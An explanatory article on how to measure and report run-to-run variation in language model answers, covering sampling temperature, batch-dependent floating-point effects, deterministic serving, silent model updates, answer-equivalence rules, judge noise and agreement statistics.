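# Measuring and Reporting Run-to-Run Inconsistency in Language Model Answers

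## What run-to-run inconsistency is and where it comes from

Run-to-run inconsistency is the variation among the answers a language model gives to the same input. Language models sample their words from a probability distribution, and the computers that run them introduce small numerical differences, so identical requests can return different answers. Anyone who scores a model on a test, checks what it refuses to do or relies on it for medical advice therefore sees only a sample of the answers it could have given. Researchers measure the variation mostly with statistics from psychometrics (the study of psychological measurement) and clinical research, where people have long had to check whether two raters agree or whether a repeated test gives the same result.

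*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) uses a multiple-choice problem from the German Physics Olympiad about two batteries and two light bulbs. Four statements, A to D, describe how long the bulbs burn under different wirings, and only D is correct. Suppose a model receives this problem ten times, each time in a fresh session with the same settings, and picks D seven times and B three times.

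The problem is an *item*, which means one fixed input, and each of the ten answers is a *run*. The *per-item probability* p_i is the share of all possible runs on item i that have a given outcome, which here is a correct answer. We cannot observe p_i directly, but we can estimate it from the runs. Seven of the ten were correct, which gives an estimate of about 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.9.

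If a correct run scores 1 and an incorrect run scores 0, the variance of the score across runs is p_i(1 − p_i), or 0.21 in the example. This *within-item variance* peaks at 0.25, when the model is right half the time, and is zero when the model is always right or always wrong. A test with many items also has *between-item variance*, because some questions are harder than others and their true mean scores differ.

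### Consistent is not the same as correct

Four imaginary models, each asked the battery question ten times, show how agreement and correctness come apart.

| | Most common answer is right | Most common answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **All runs agree** | D ten times | B ten times |
| **Runs disagree** | D seven times, B three times | B five times, C three times, D twice |

A model can be perfectly consistent and always wrong. If the correct answer to a question is D, a model that picks B on all ten runs has the same within-item variance as one that picks D on all ten, namely zero, so telling them apart requires the answer key. The variance of the score can also be zero when the answers differ between runs. For example, a model that rotates among A, B and C scores 0 every time.

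In measurement theory, *reliability* is how closely repeated measurements agree, or how well they tell items apart. *Validity* is whether the answers are right, or whether a test measures what its makers intended. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) applies both terms to language models. Within reliability, it distinguishes test-retest consistency, across repeated runs of the same prompt, from parallel-forms equivalence, across prompts with different wording but the same meaning.

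Run-to-run inconsistency is a lack of test-retest reliability, meaning that a model answers the same prompt differently when it is repeated. Sensitivity to rewording is a lack of parallel-forms reliability, and a model can have either problem without the other. For example, Lin's collection includes moral judgements that shift when a label changes from "Case 1" to "(A)". A model with that weakness might still answer each version identically in a hundred runs.

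Drift is a change in behaviour over time that occurs because the provider altered the model or the system that serves it. Usage varies, and *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) applies the word both to variation among exact repeats and to variation after small changes in the prompt. The narrower sense is more useful because it separates change over time from run-to-run variation, and either can occur without the other. For example, a model that gives the same answer on every run can still drift if an update changes that answer.

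### Token sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice is. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts the next step.

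Suppose the model is about to name its choice in the battery problem and has only three candidate tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

| Next token | Logit | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0 |

If the answer consisted of this one token, p_i would be 0.67 at temperature 1 and 0.87 at temperature 0.5. Lowering the temperature increases agreement between runs by raising the probability of whichever token already has the highest logit. If that token had been B, the same change would have made the model give the wrong answer more often.

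The last column is *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, and serving software treats a temperature of zero as a request for greedy decoding. With greedy decoding, a token with a lead of 0.67 is chosen every time, which hides how unsure the model was.

Most answers contain many tokens, and each token is a separate draw, so the chance that two runs differ grows with length. Suppose the leading token has a probability of 0.99 at every step. The chance that a 200-token answer consists entirely of leading tokens is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Two runs will therefore rarely match word for word, even when they reach the same conclusion. An early draw also affects every later one, because the model computes each new set of logits from the text so far.

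All of this is deliberate, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) calls it intentional non-determinism. The paper distinguishes it from unintentional non-determinism, in which the logits themselves fluctuate between identical requests.

### Why greedy decoding still varies

Greedy decoding chooses tokens without randomness, but on a shared server it usually doesn't guarantee identical text across runs because of how computers add numbers. Providers have encouraged the belief that it does. For example, Cohere's documentation page *Temperature* says that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output".

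Computers store the numbers inside a model in floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. The computer rounds the result of each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0, because rounding the first sum drops the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He repeatedly shuffled and added eight numbers whose true sum is zero and got 102 different totals.

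He rejects what was the popular explanation for why the order changes from one request to the next. According to that explanation, the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, and their partial sums are added in that order. But the same GPU multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times returns the same bits every time, and the finishing order almost never affects the results of the operations that a model needs to compute its next logits. A server given exactly the same set of requests will return exactly the same outputs.

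What changes is the set of requests. The chain runs as follows:

1. A server collects the requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together. Heavy traffic makes large batches and light traffic makes small ones.
2. The kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out each operation, adapt to the size of the batch. With a large batch, each core can add up one request's whole sum by itself. With a small batch many cores would stand idle, so the kernel splits one request's sum across several cores and combines the partial sums afterwards.
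3. The same numbers, grouped differently, round differently. The logits shift by a tiny amount.
4. Usually the shift has no effect, because the leading token leads by far more than the rounding error. Where two tokens nearly tie, the shift can swap them.
5. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text may go elsewhere.

Other users' traffic acts as a hidden random input, changing between runs even when the user's own request does not. Kernels have *batch invariance* if their results for a request do not depend on the rest of the batch, but most kernels in ordinary use lack this property.

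The post includes an experiment that shows the size of the effect. He sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens per run. The 1,000 completions contained 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

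Both versions of the birthplace are true, so the first divergence did not change any facts. Most of the divergence happened later, since 992 runs were still identical after 103 tokens but the most common final text appeared only 78 times. He counted distinct strings and did not check whether the 80 texts contradicted each other. The experiment establishes the cause for one model and one prompt, but it does not show how often that cause matters to someone who wants an answer.

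*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 school-level arithmetic problems, on SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. Changing only the load on the server changed the answer on 33 problems, or 2.5%. So the numerical effect does reach final answers, but only a small minority of them, at least where the answers are short and the problems fairly easy.

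An earlier experiment found much larger swings, before anyone had identified the mechanism. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five models prominent at the time (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, and Mixtral-8x7B) on eight multiple-choice tasks from two standard benchmarks. They ran every task ten times, both with and without worked examples in the prompt, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. On some tasks, the accuracy of the best run exceeded that of the worst by up to 15%. No model gave repeatable accuracy on all eight tasks.

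The results for single questions are more informative than the totals. On 100 college mathematics questions, with examples in the prompt, GPT-4o answered 88 correctly in at least one of the ten runs and 44 correctly in all ten. That leaves 44 questions, nearly half the test, that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong under settings meant to prevent this. On 50 questions the chosen option never changed, even though the surrounding text did. GPT-4o always got 44 of those 50 right, so it must have picked the same wrong option in all ten runs on the other six.

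Atil and colleagues could not see inside the commercial services, so they could only guess that batching caused the variation. When they ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its outputs stopped varying, which fits the later explanation. They also found less agreement among longer outputs, as one would expect if each extra token is another chance for a near-tie to flip. The models are now old, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones, but the 2026 measurements on SGLang show that the mechanism still exists.

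### Deterministic serving and its price

Operators can remove the variation, but the server then runs more slowly. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, a server running the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on vLLM, a leading open-source serving program, took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short completions. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42.

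Both programs have since adopted the idea. SGLang added a deterministic mode within weeks. The announcement from the group behind it, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), reported an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% for the increase from 26 to 42 seconds. As of late 2026, neither program uses such a mode unless the operator turns it on. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists the option as disabled by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature a beta and lists models on which the developers have validated it, including versions of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Llama 3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

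Estimates of how much deterministic serving slows inference vary considerably with the workload. On four-GPU deployments of larger models, Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per output token as normal, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request requiring deterministic output forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. The paper gives this as a likely reason deterministic serving remained largely confined to debugging and verification.

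The slowdown may not last. *Detent* lets the server keep its fast kernels and fixes only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel is chosen. This takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the shape of each batch with padding, and reports 15 to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant serving.

Even a batch-invariant server can return varying results, because it may process a long prompt in one piece or several, and may reuse stored intermediate results when a new prompt begins like an earlier one, as happens when someone sends the same question ten times. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang return the same logits, bit for bit, when batching, prompt splitting and reuse vary. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B,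 all four showed mismatches in every category; vLLM's mode with one common attention kernel matched 193 of 296 pairs when only the batch changed, compared with 70 for the ordinary mode. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of validated models, and Qin and colleagues describe the mismatches as limits of scope, not necessarily bugs. A difference in the last bit of a logit also matters much less than a different answer. Still, it is worth testing a deterministic mode on the model in question before relying on it.

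Determinism can mislead anyone who measures inconsistency. Sampling above temperature zero uses a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. SGLang's deterministic mode uses a seed of 42 unless the user sends another, so ten runs of a prompt at temperature 1 will return the same answer. An evaluator who treats them as ten separate draws will wrongly record perfect consistency. Estimating p_i on such a system requires a new seed for each run.

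### Models that no longer accept a temperature

For years, the standard advice to researchers who wanted repeatable results was to set the temperature to zero. They cannot do this on many current models, especially reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

OpenAI's reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that parameter support differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. The forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* describes a user who set the temperature to 0.1 on a small GPT-5 model and got an error stating that only the default of 1 was available. A table in a second thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists one exception, GPT-5.2, which accepts a temperature setting when the user turns its reasoning off.

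Anthropic has also dropped the temperature setting. The *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which resells access to many providers' models, lists temperature and two related sampling controls as removed from Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same removal for Sonnet. Google kept temperature for Gemini 3, but its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0 because lower values may cause looping or worse performance on complex mathematics and reasoning. The software developer Schmalbach, summarising later guidance from Google, reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores temperature and that future generations will reject requests that include it.

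A model that ignores the temperature parameter is more likely to mislead researchers than one that returns an error, because old code still runs and a paper may then report "temperature 0" for answers that the model sampled at its default. As a result, most measurements of the leading commercial models now include the full spread of ordinary sampling, and only repeated runs can show how wide that spread is. Reasoning makes the spread harder to predict from any single token's probability, since the model may sample thousands of tokens before the answer.

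### Tools, retrieval and long conversations

Some run-to-run inconsistency comes from outside the model. Many deployed models search the web, query a company's documents or run code, and the results are added to the text from which the model continues. These results can differ between runs. A search engine may rank pages differently an hour later, or a program may time out on one run and finish on the next. From the user's perspective, this variation still counts as run-to-run inconsistency because the input hasn't changed. To find out how much of it comes from the tools, an evaluator can record the tool results from one run and replay them in the others.

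Early differences between runs can also grow more in long interactions. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. Average performance was 90% when the model received the full task at once and 65% when a simulated user revealed it piece by piece. Aptitude, meaning performance in the best-case runs, fell slightly, while unreliability, the gap between best-case and worst-case runs, increased greatly. Models tended to guess at missing details early, commit to the guess and fail to recover. The simulated user was itself a language model that rephrased each piece to suit the conversation, so the inputs were not identical across runs and the measured gap includes some sensitivity to wording. It is still plausible that differences compound across turns, as they do across tokens, because each turn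 builds on the last.

### Silent updates and drift

The causes described so far can produce inconsistency even when the model stays the same, but providers also change the model or the system around it. They fix safety problems, swap hardware, or replace a model with a compressed version that costs less to run, often without notice. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) for Grok on the social network X was altered three times in 2025. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

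To find out how common unannounced changes are, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves one particular model) from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x", requested one token and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the team compared averages over neighbouring windows of 24 hourly samples and flagged only jumps that far exceeded an endpoint's usual noise. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the changes, while the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. Researchers who choose open-weight models for their stability may therefore still encounter changes if they use them through a commercial host.

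No provider confirmed a specific change, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from a new GPU, and it needs probabilities that fewer than a quarter of the endpoints on OpenRouter return. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a successor that uses only the returned tokens, and tests it on 131 endpoints.

Measuring drift requires telling it apart from ordinary scatter between runs. Ten runs in one afternoon cannot show drift, and with one run a day for ten days, a difference between two days could be either drift or scatter. Separating them requires several runs at each of many time points, spread over several weeks. The runs within a time point give the within-item variance. If scatter is the only source of variation, the variance of the n-run averages across time points should be the within-item variance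 divided by n. Drift appears as a trend, step or cycle in those averages that is larger than scatter alone would produce.

*Agents of Discovery* (2025) repeated one data-analysis task with a system of GPT-4.1 agents over five days, partly because OpenAI's interface didn't let the researchers set a random seed. Average performance held fairly steady. Failed runs were concentrated on two days, with five on Monday and four on Wednesday, but the researchers judged this to be normal fluctuation given how often the system failed anyway.

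Tschisgale and Wulff used the design at full scale. They put the battery question to one dated version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, at temperature 1, and collected 6,930 answers. Each answer earned a quarter of a point for each of the four statements it classified correctly. The mean score was 0.63 and the standard deviation 0.26, so a single run gave little information about the model's typical performance even on this one question. They found no upward or downward trend over the three months. This agrees with Chauvin and colleagues, who monitored the same version over an overlapping period and detected no change.

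Using Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular cycles, Tschisgale and Wulff found six cycles with periods between about nine hours and seven days. Together, these accounted for 20% of the variance in the three-hourly averages and swings of up to 14% of the scoring scale. They suspect server load is the cause, since providers under pressure may run models in ways that use less compute. They acknowledge that they cannot establish this from their data.

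The evidence for a rhythm is weaker than the evidence that there was no trend. Single runs had a standard deviation of 0.26, or a variance of 0.068, so averages of ten independent runs should have a variance of about 0.0068 even without a rhythm. The variance of the actual averages, calculated from the published strength of the six cycles and their 20% share of the variance, is about 0.0069. A real rhythm of the reported size would have raised it to roughly 0.0080. The significance test also covered some 88 frequencies, each at the 5% level, so about four would be expected to pass by chance. For this question and this model, ordinary run-to-run variation explains nearly all the movement in the averages. A daily or weekly cycle remains a conjecture, which could be tested with more items, more runs per time point and a privately hosted model for comparison.

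Their advice on scheduling is sound whether or not the cycle is real. They recommend spreading measurements evenly over a full week, at least daily and with several repetitions at each time point, so that one busy or quiet period isn't mistaken for the model's usual behaviour. Lin also recommends recording the exact model version and the date of every query, because an unannounced update can make a study impossible to replicate, and without dates nobody can later tell which answers came before it.

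## Deciding whether two answers are the same

The battery problem has four possible answers, so it is easy to tell whether two runs agree. But most questions people ask a deployed model have open-ended answers, and for those the measured inconsistency depends on the rule for counting two answers as the same.

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache, and the prompt tells the model to begin with yes or no. Two runs return these answers:

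- "No. Ibuprofen stops platelets from working properly, so you could bleed more easily. Take paracetamol instead."
- "No. Ibuprofen can damage the stomach lining. Paracetamol is a better choice."

| Rule | What has to match | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every character | Different |
| Identical parsed answer | The opening "yes" or "no" | Same |
| Same meaning | Everything the answers assert | Different, because the reasons differ |
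| Same practical consequence | What the patient would do | Same |

The rules are listed roughly from strictest to loosest, but a parser can be the loosest because it discards everything outside the part it extracts. If the second answer had been "No, not together. Wait two hours after your warfarin, then take it", the parsed answers would still match, although one patient would avoid ibuprofen and the other would take it.

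The right rule for deciding whether two answers are the same depends on how they will be used. A program that reads the output may need identical text, while in a hospital, what matters is whether the difference would affect the patient. Judging that usually takes someone who knows the field, such as the clinicians who classify differences between a chatbot's answers in medical studies.

A pass/fail score is a poor way to judge whether two answers are the same. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) ran two small open-weight models as clinical agents that place orders in health records, with five identical runs per task. At temperature 0.7, the larger model placed orders on 43 tasks, and the set of orders varied between runs on all of them. On 28 tasks, the runs differed in a dose, a coded value or the substance to be tested. On 22 of the 43, the benchmark gave the runs the same failing verdict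 even though their behaviour differed materially. These models are too weak to represent current clinical systems, but the scoring problem would affect any model, because a pass/fail benchmark gives all wrong orders the same score.

A strict rule can count equivalent answers as different. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 software requirements into logical formulas, five times each. They counted two formulas as the same only if their structure matched exactly, apart from the choice of symbols and redundant parentheses. GPT 5.2 was the least consistent model by this rule, with 37% of its pairs of runs matching, but the most accurate on a single attempt, at 83%. Some of its mismatched formulas were logically equivalent.

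### Total agreement rates

Atil and colleagues defined two measures for their temperature-zero experiment. *TARr@N*, the total agreement rate over raw text, is the percentage of items on which all N runs return identical text. *TARa@N* is the percentage on which all N parsed answers match, whether or not they are right. GPT-4o's results over ten runs, with worked examples in the prompt, show how much the two measures can differ.

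| Task | TARr@10 | TARa@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Following navigation instructions | 46.0 | 99.6 |
| Picking the funniest edit of a name | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| Professional accounting | 4.6 | 66.7 |
| College mathematics | 0.0 | 50.0 |

Two of the tasks have a raw-text agreement rate of zero but very different agreement rates for parsed answers, so raw-text agreement is a poor guide to whether the answers agree.

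Both rates tend to fall as N grows, because one differing run disqualifies an item. If a model gives one answer on 90% of runs and another on the remaining 10%, two runs match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but ten runs all match with probability about 0.35. A rate over two runs is therefore not comparable to a rate over ten.

Parser errors can also distort the parsed rate. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a program that searched a grading model's verdicts for "CORRECT" before searching for "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program read every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT" and reported perfect initial accuracy on trivia questions for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers noticed because they had read transcripts containing wrong answers. In a consistency study, the same bug would make the runs appear to agree perfectly.

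### Embedding similarity

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two answers' embeddings equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Computing it takes little compute and works on answers of any format, but the result depends mainly on topic. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grant funding. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. Any threshold that accepts the harmless rewording would also accept the contradiction. In the warfarin case, that could mean treating "take ibuprofen"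 and "do not take ibuprofen" as the same advice. The weakness is not equally severe in all embedding models. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that extra training on synthetic examples significantly improves how an embedding model handles negation.

Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, used cosine similarity to measure run-to-run inconsistency. They gave DeepSeek-V3 a published paper about a simulation model and a standard form of 44 questions about its use of data, and ran the same prompt eight times in fresh sessions. The mean similarity over all questions and all 28 pairs of runs was 0.664. It was 0.921 for factual questions, 0.750 for descriptive ones ("what data were used?") and 0.551 for explanatory ones ("why?").

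The factual figure comes from a single question, which asked for the paper's bibliographic reference. The gap between the 23 descriptive and 13 explanatory questions is better supported but harder to interpret, because explanations can be worded in more ways, which lowers similarity even when the content agrees. Siebers and Frantz treat cosine similarity as a coarse indicator of topical overlap and note that a low value does not necessarily mean disagreement. We can't tell from a mean of 0.664 what share of answers contradict each other.

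### Grouping by mutual entailment

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Entailment models classify a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and a general language model can do the same job. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar used such judgements in 2023 to group answers by meaning, as a step in computing semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *SENECA* (2026) and *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describe the procedure:

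1. Put the question in front of each answer, so that a short answer makes sense by itself.
2. Let the first answer start a group.
3. Compare the next answer with one representative of each existing group, in both directions.
4. If each entails the other, add the answer to that group. If it matches no group, let it start a new one.

Requiring entailment in both directions keeps a vague answer from being grouped with every specific one. The first warfarin answer entails "don't take ibuprofen", but "don't take ibuprofen" does not entail anything about platelets. The two warfarin answers also fall into separate groups, because neither reason implies the other.

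Sorting answers into groups only makes sense if A matches C whenever A matches B and B matches C. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a condition on the equivalence rule, but a model's pairwise judgments may not satisfy it. A model might judge "around 1998" the same as "around 2000", and "around 2000" the same as "around 2002", but "around 1998" different from "around 2002". The number of groups can then depend on the order of the answers. *HEDGE* (2025) avoids this by merging all answers linked by a chain of matches, but this can put "around 1998" and "around 2002" in the same group.

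Separating answers that mean the same thing inflates the measured disagreement, and grouping answers that differ hides it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which a language model grouped answers to short factual questions with about 94% accuracy, and wordy refusals caused most of the errors. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs of answers that a small entailment model had merged and found that 8% clearly should not have been. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), entailment and embeddings matched human groupings about equally well.

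Entailment is a poor rule for deciding whether two pieces of code are the same. *Functional Entropy* (2026) found that entailment put all the answers into one group for more than 80% of Python and SQL prompts. Comparing the programs' behavior produced many more groups and separated correct code from incorrect code much better.

### Answers that are lists

When the answer is a list, someone has to decide which entries match before counting the differences. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, studied this with 100 customer-support records and three questions, which asked for the top five reasons for feedback, the top three customer problems and the most important feature requests. They requested ten runs per question from each of eight frontier models. Each answer listed themes and the number of records behind each.

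To compare two runs, they embedded the theme names and allowed a match only where the cosine similarity was at least 0.82. Each theme could match at most one theme in the other run, so a single broad theme could not absorb several narrow ones. With K₁ and K₂ themes in the two runs and M matches, the *theme churn* is

1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

Two lists of five themes with three matches have a churn of 0.4. For matching themes, *volume disagreement* is the difference between the two counts divided by the larger count, so counts of 40 and 50 give 0.2. Bagal and colleagues averaged both measures over all pairs of runs and then over the three questions.

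Churn ranged from 0.616 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.877 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For lists of equal length, 0.616 means that 38% of the themes in one run had a counterpart in another. The counts of matched themes differed by 8 to 25% on average. The question format may cause part of the churn. If two complaints nearly tie for third place in a top-three list, replacing one with the other produces a churn of 0.33 even though the model's overall assessment of the feedback has barely changed.

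The matching rule also had a large effect. In a second set of runs with Fable 5 on the same 100 records, churn was 0.552 at a threshold of 0.82. Rematching the same stored answers gave 0.357 at a threshold of 0.76 and 0.812 at 0.90. A churn figure therefore means little without its threshold. Comparisons between systems depended less on the threshold. An agent that looked up themes in a fixed, prebuilt taxonomy had churn between 0.000 and 0.040 at the same three thresholds. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records, the taxonomy reduced churn from 0.765 to 0.104. Bagal and colleagues point out that rebuilding the taxonomy could bring the instability back, and that they measured stability, not correctness.

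### The judge as a second source of variation

Applying the looser rules usually takes a *judge*, a person or model that classifies or scores the answers, and a judge can rate the same answer differently each time. Suppose a model gives the same answer on every run, and a judge randomly labels that answer acceptable 90% of the time and unacceptable 10% of the time. Two runs will then receive different labels 18% of the time, so a perfectly consistent model will look inconsistent.

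Judging one stored answer repeatedly measures only the judge's noise, while judging fresh answers measures the combined noise of the judge and the model. Collecting several fresh answers to each item and judging each one several times separates the two sources. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about business documents, collecting three sets of answers from each model and grading every set three times.

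The variance among gradings of the same answers estimates the judge variance, σ_J². The variance of the average scores of the answer sets contains the model's own variance plus what remains of the judge's after averaging over m gradings:

variance of averages = σ_A² + σ_J² / m

Subtracting σ_J²/m from the variance between answer sets leaves σ_A², the variance due to the model. For GPT-5.5 Thinking, the standard deviation was 0.15 percentage points between gradings and 0.45 between answer sets. The corrected variance is 0.45² − 0.15²/3 = 0.195, which gives a standard deviation of 0.44, so the judge contributed almost nothing to the spread between answer sets. Shaik and colleagues conclude that the money is better spent on new answers than on more gradings. They also base their confidence interval on three observations rather than nine, because the three gradings of each set share whatever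 was unusual about its answers.

Judge noise was small here partly because each score combined 5,414 yes-or-no claims, each decided by a majority of three judges. Single verdicts are much less stable. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had a fixed version of GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, compare stored answers from two models to 500 difficult prompts. Repeating the comparison changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts, but the changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about one point. The outcome changed on 43.4% of prompts where the judge had found a tie and on about 5% of those with a clear winner.

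The noise also differs greatly between judges. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judges ten times at temperature zero and found flip rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language model judged twice whether answers met a stated criterion and reached the same decision in 71 of 82 cases.

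Judges' verdicts vary more at higher temperatures. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated each of 29 comparisons 50 times with two small OpenAI models at temperature 1, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority for that comparison. At temperature zero, the figures were 2.8% and 7.9% for the two models. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between repeats, so some of these differences may reflect a preference for the first position rather than random noise. The 13.6% is not directly comparable with Yorke's 21.2%, which counts changes between two runs. As in the example above, if a judge departs from its majority verdict 10% of the time, its verdicts will differ in 18% of pairs of runs.

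Lowering the temperature makes a judge's scores more consistent but does not make them correct. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes 38 to 100% of the variance between repeated essay scores to the temperature of 0.7, but finds that each judge's severity hardly changed when the temperature was zero. Of the 21 judges tested in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but also a strong bias related to answer order. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores varied two to four times as much between three judge models as between ten reruns of one. Rerunning a judge can't expose a bias that all its runs share, so an evaluator also needs a second judge model or a sample of human labels.

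## Agreement statistics for answers that fall into categories

Once a rule or a judge has sorted the answers into categories, an evaluator can count how often the runs agree. Suppose a model receives each of five prompts four times, and a judge sorts the twenty responses into full answers, partial answers and refusals.

| Prompt | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Matching pairs of runs | Modal share |
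|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 6 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 of 6 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.75 |
| All | 8 | 3 | 9 | 20 of 30 | 0.80 (mean) |

The *modal share* is the fraction of runs on an item that give its most common answer. *Percent agreement* is the share of pairs of runs on the same item that match, here 20 of 30, or 67%. For an item with n runs, n_k of them in category k, the share of matching pairs is

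P_i = Σ_k n_k(n_k − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

The consistency score that Newcomb and Ochoa calculated for logical formulas is this quantity, averaged over the requirements.

The modal share is biased upward when there are few runs. If a model refuses a prompt exactly half the time, the most common response accounts for 69% of four runs on average and 62% of ten, because one response usually leads by chance. Percent agreement has the same expected value for two runs as for ten, so it doesn't have this bias and is easier to compare across studies than the total agreement rate.

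### Correcting for chance

Two runs can agree often just because one category is common. Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, had a 20-billion-parameter model label about 15,000 child-welfare records twice by the substances involved. The runs agreed on whether there was any substance problem in 99.1% of records, and on particular substances in 92.1% to 97.1%. The paper gives no chance-corrected figure for these repeats. If each run independently put a label on a random 3% of records, the two runs would still agree on 94.2% of them (0.97² + 0.03²). Readers therefore can't judge whether 95% agreement is impressive without knowing how common the label is.

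The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the usual correction in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960):

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o stands for how often the raters actually agree, and P_e for how often they would agree through luck alone. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. *Cohen's kappa* applies to exactly two raters. To find P_e, it multiplies the first rater's share of answers in each category by the second rater's share and adds up the products.

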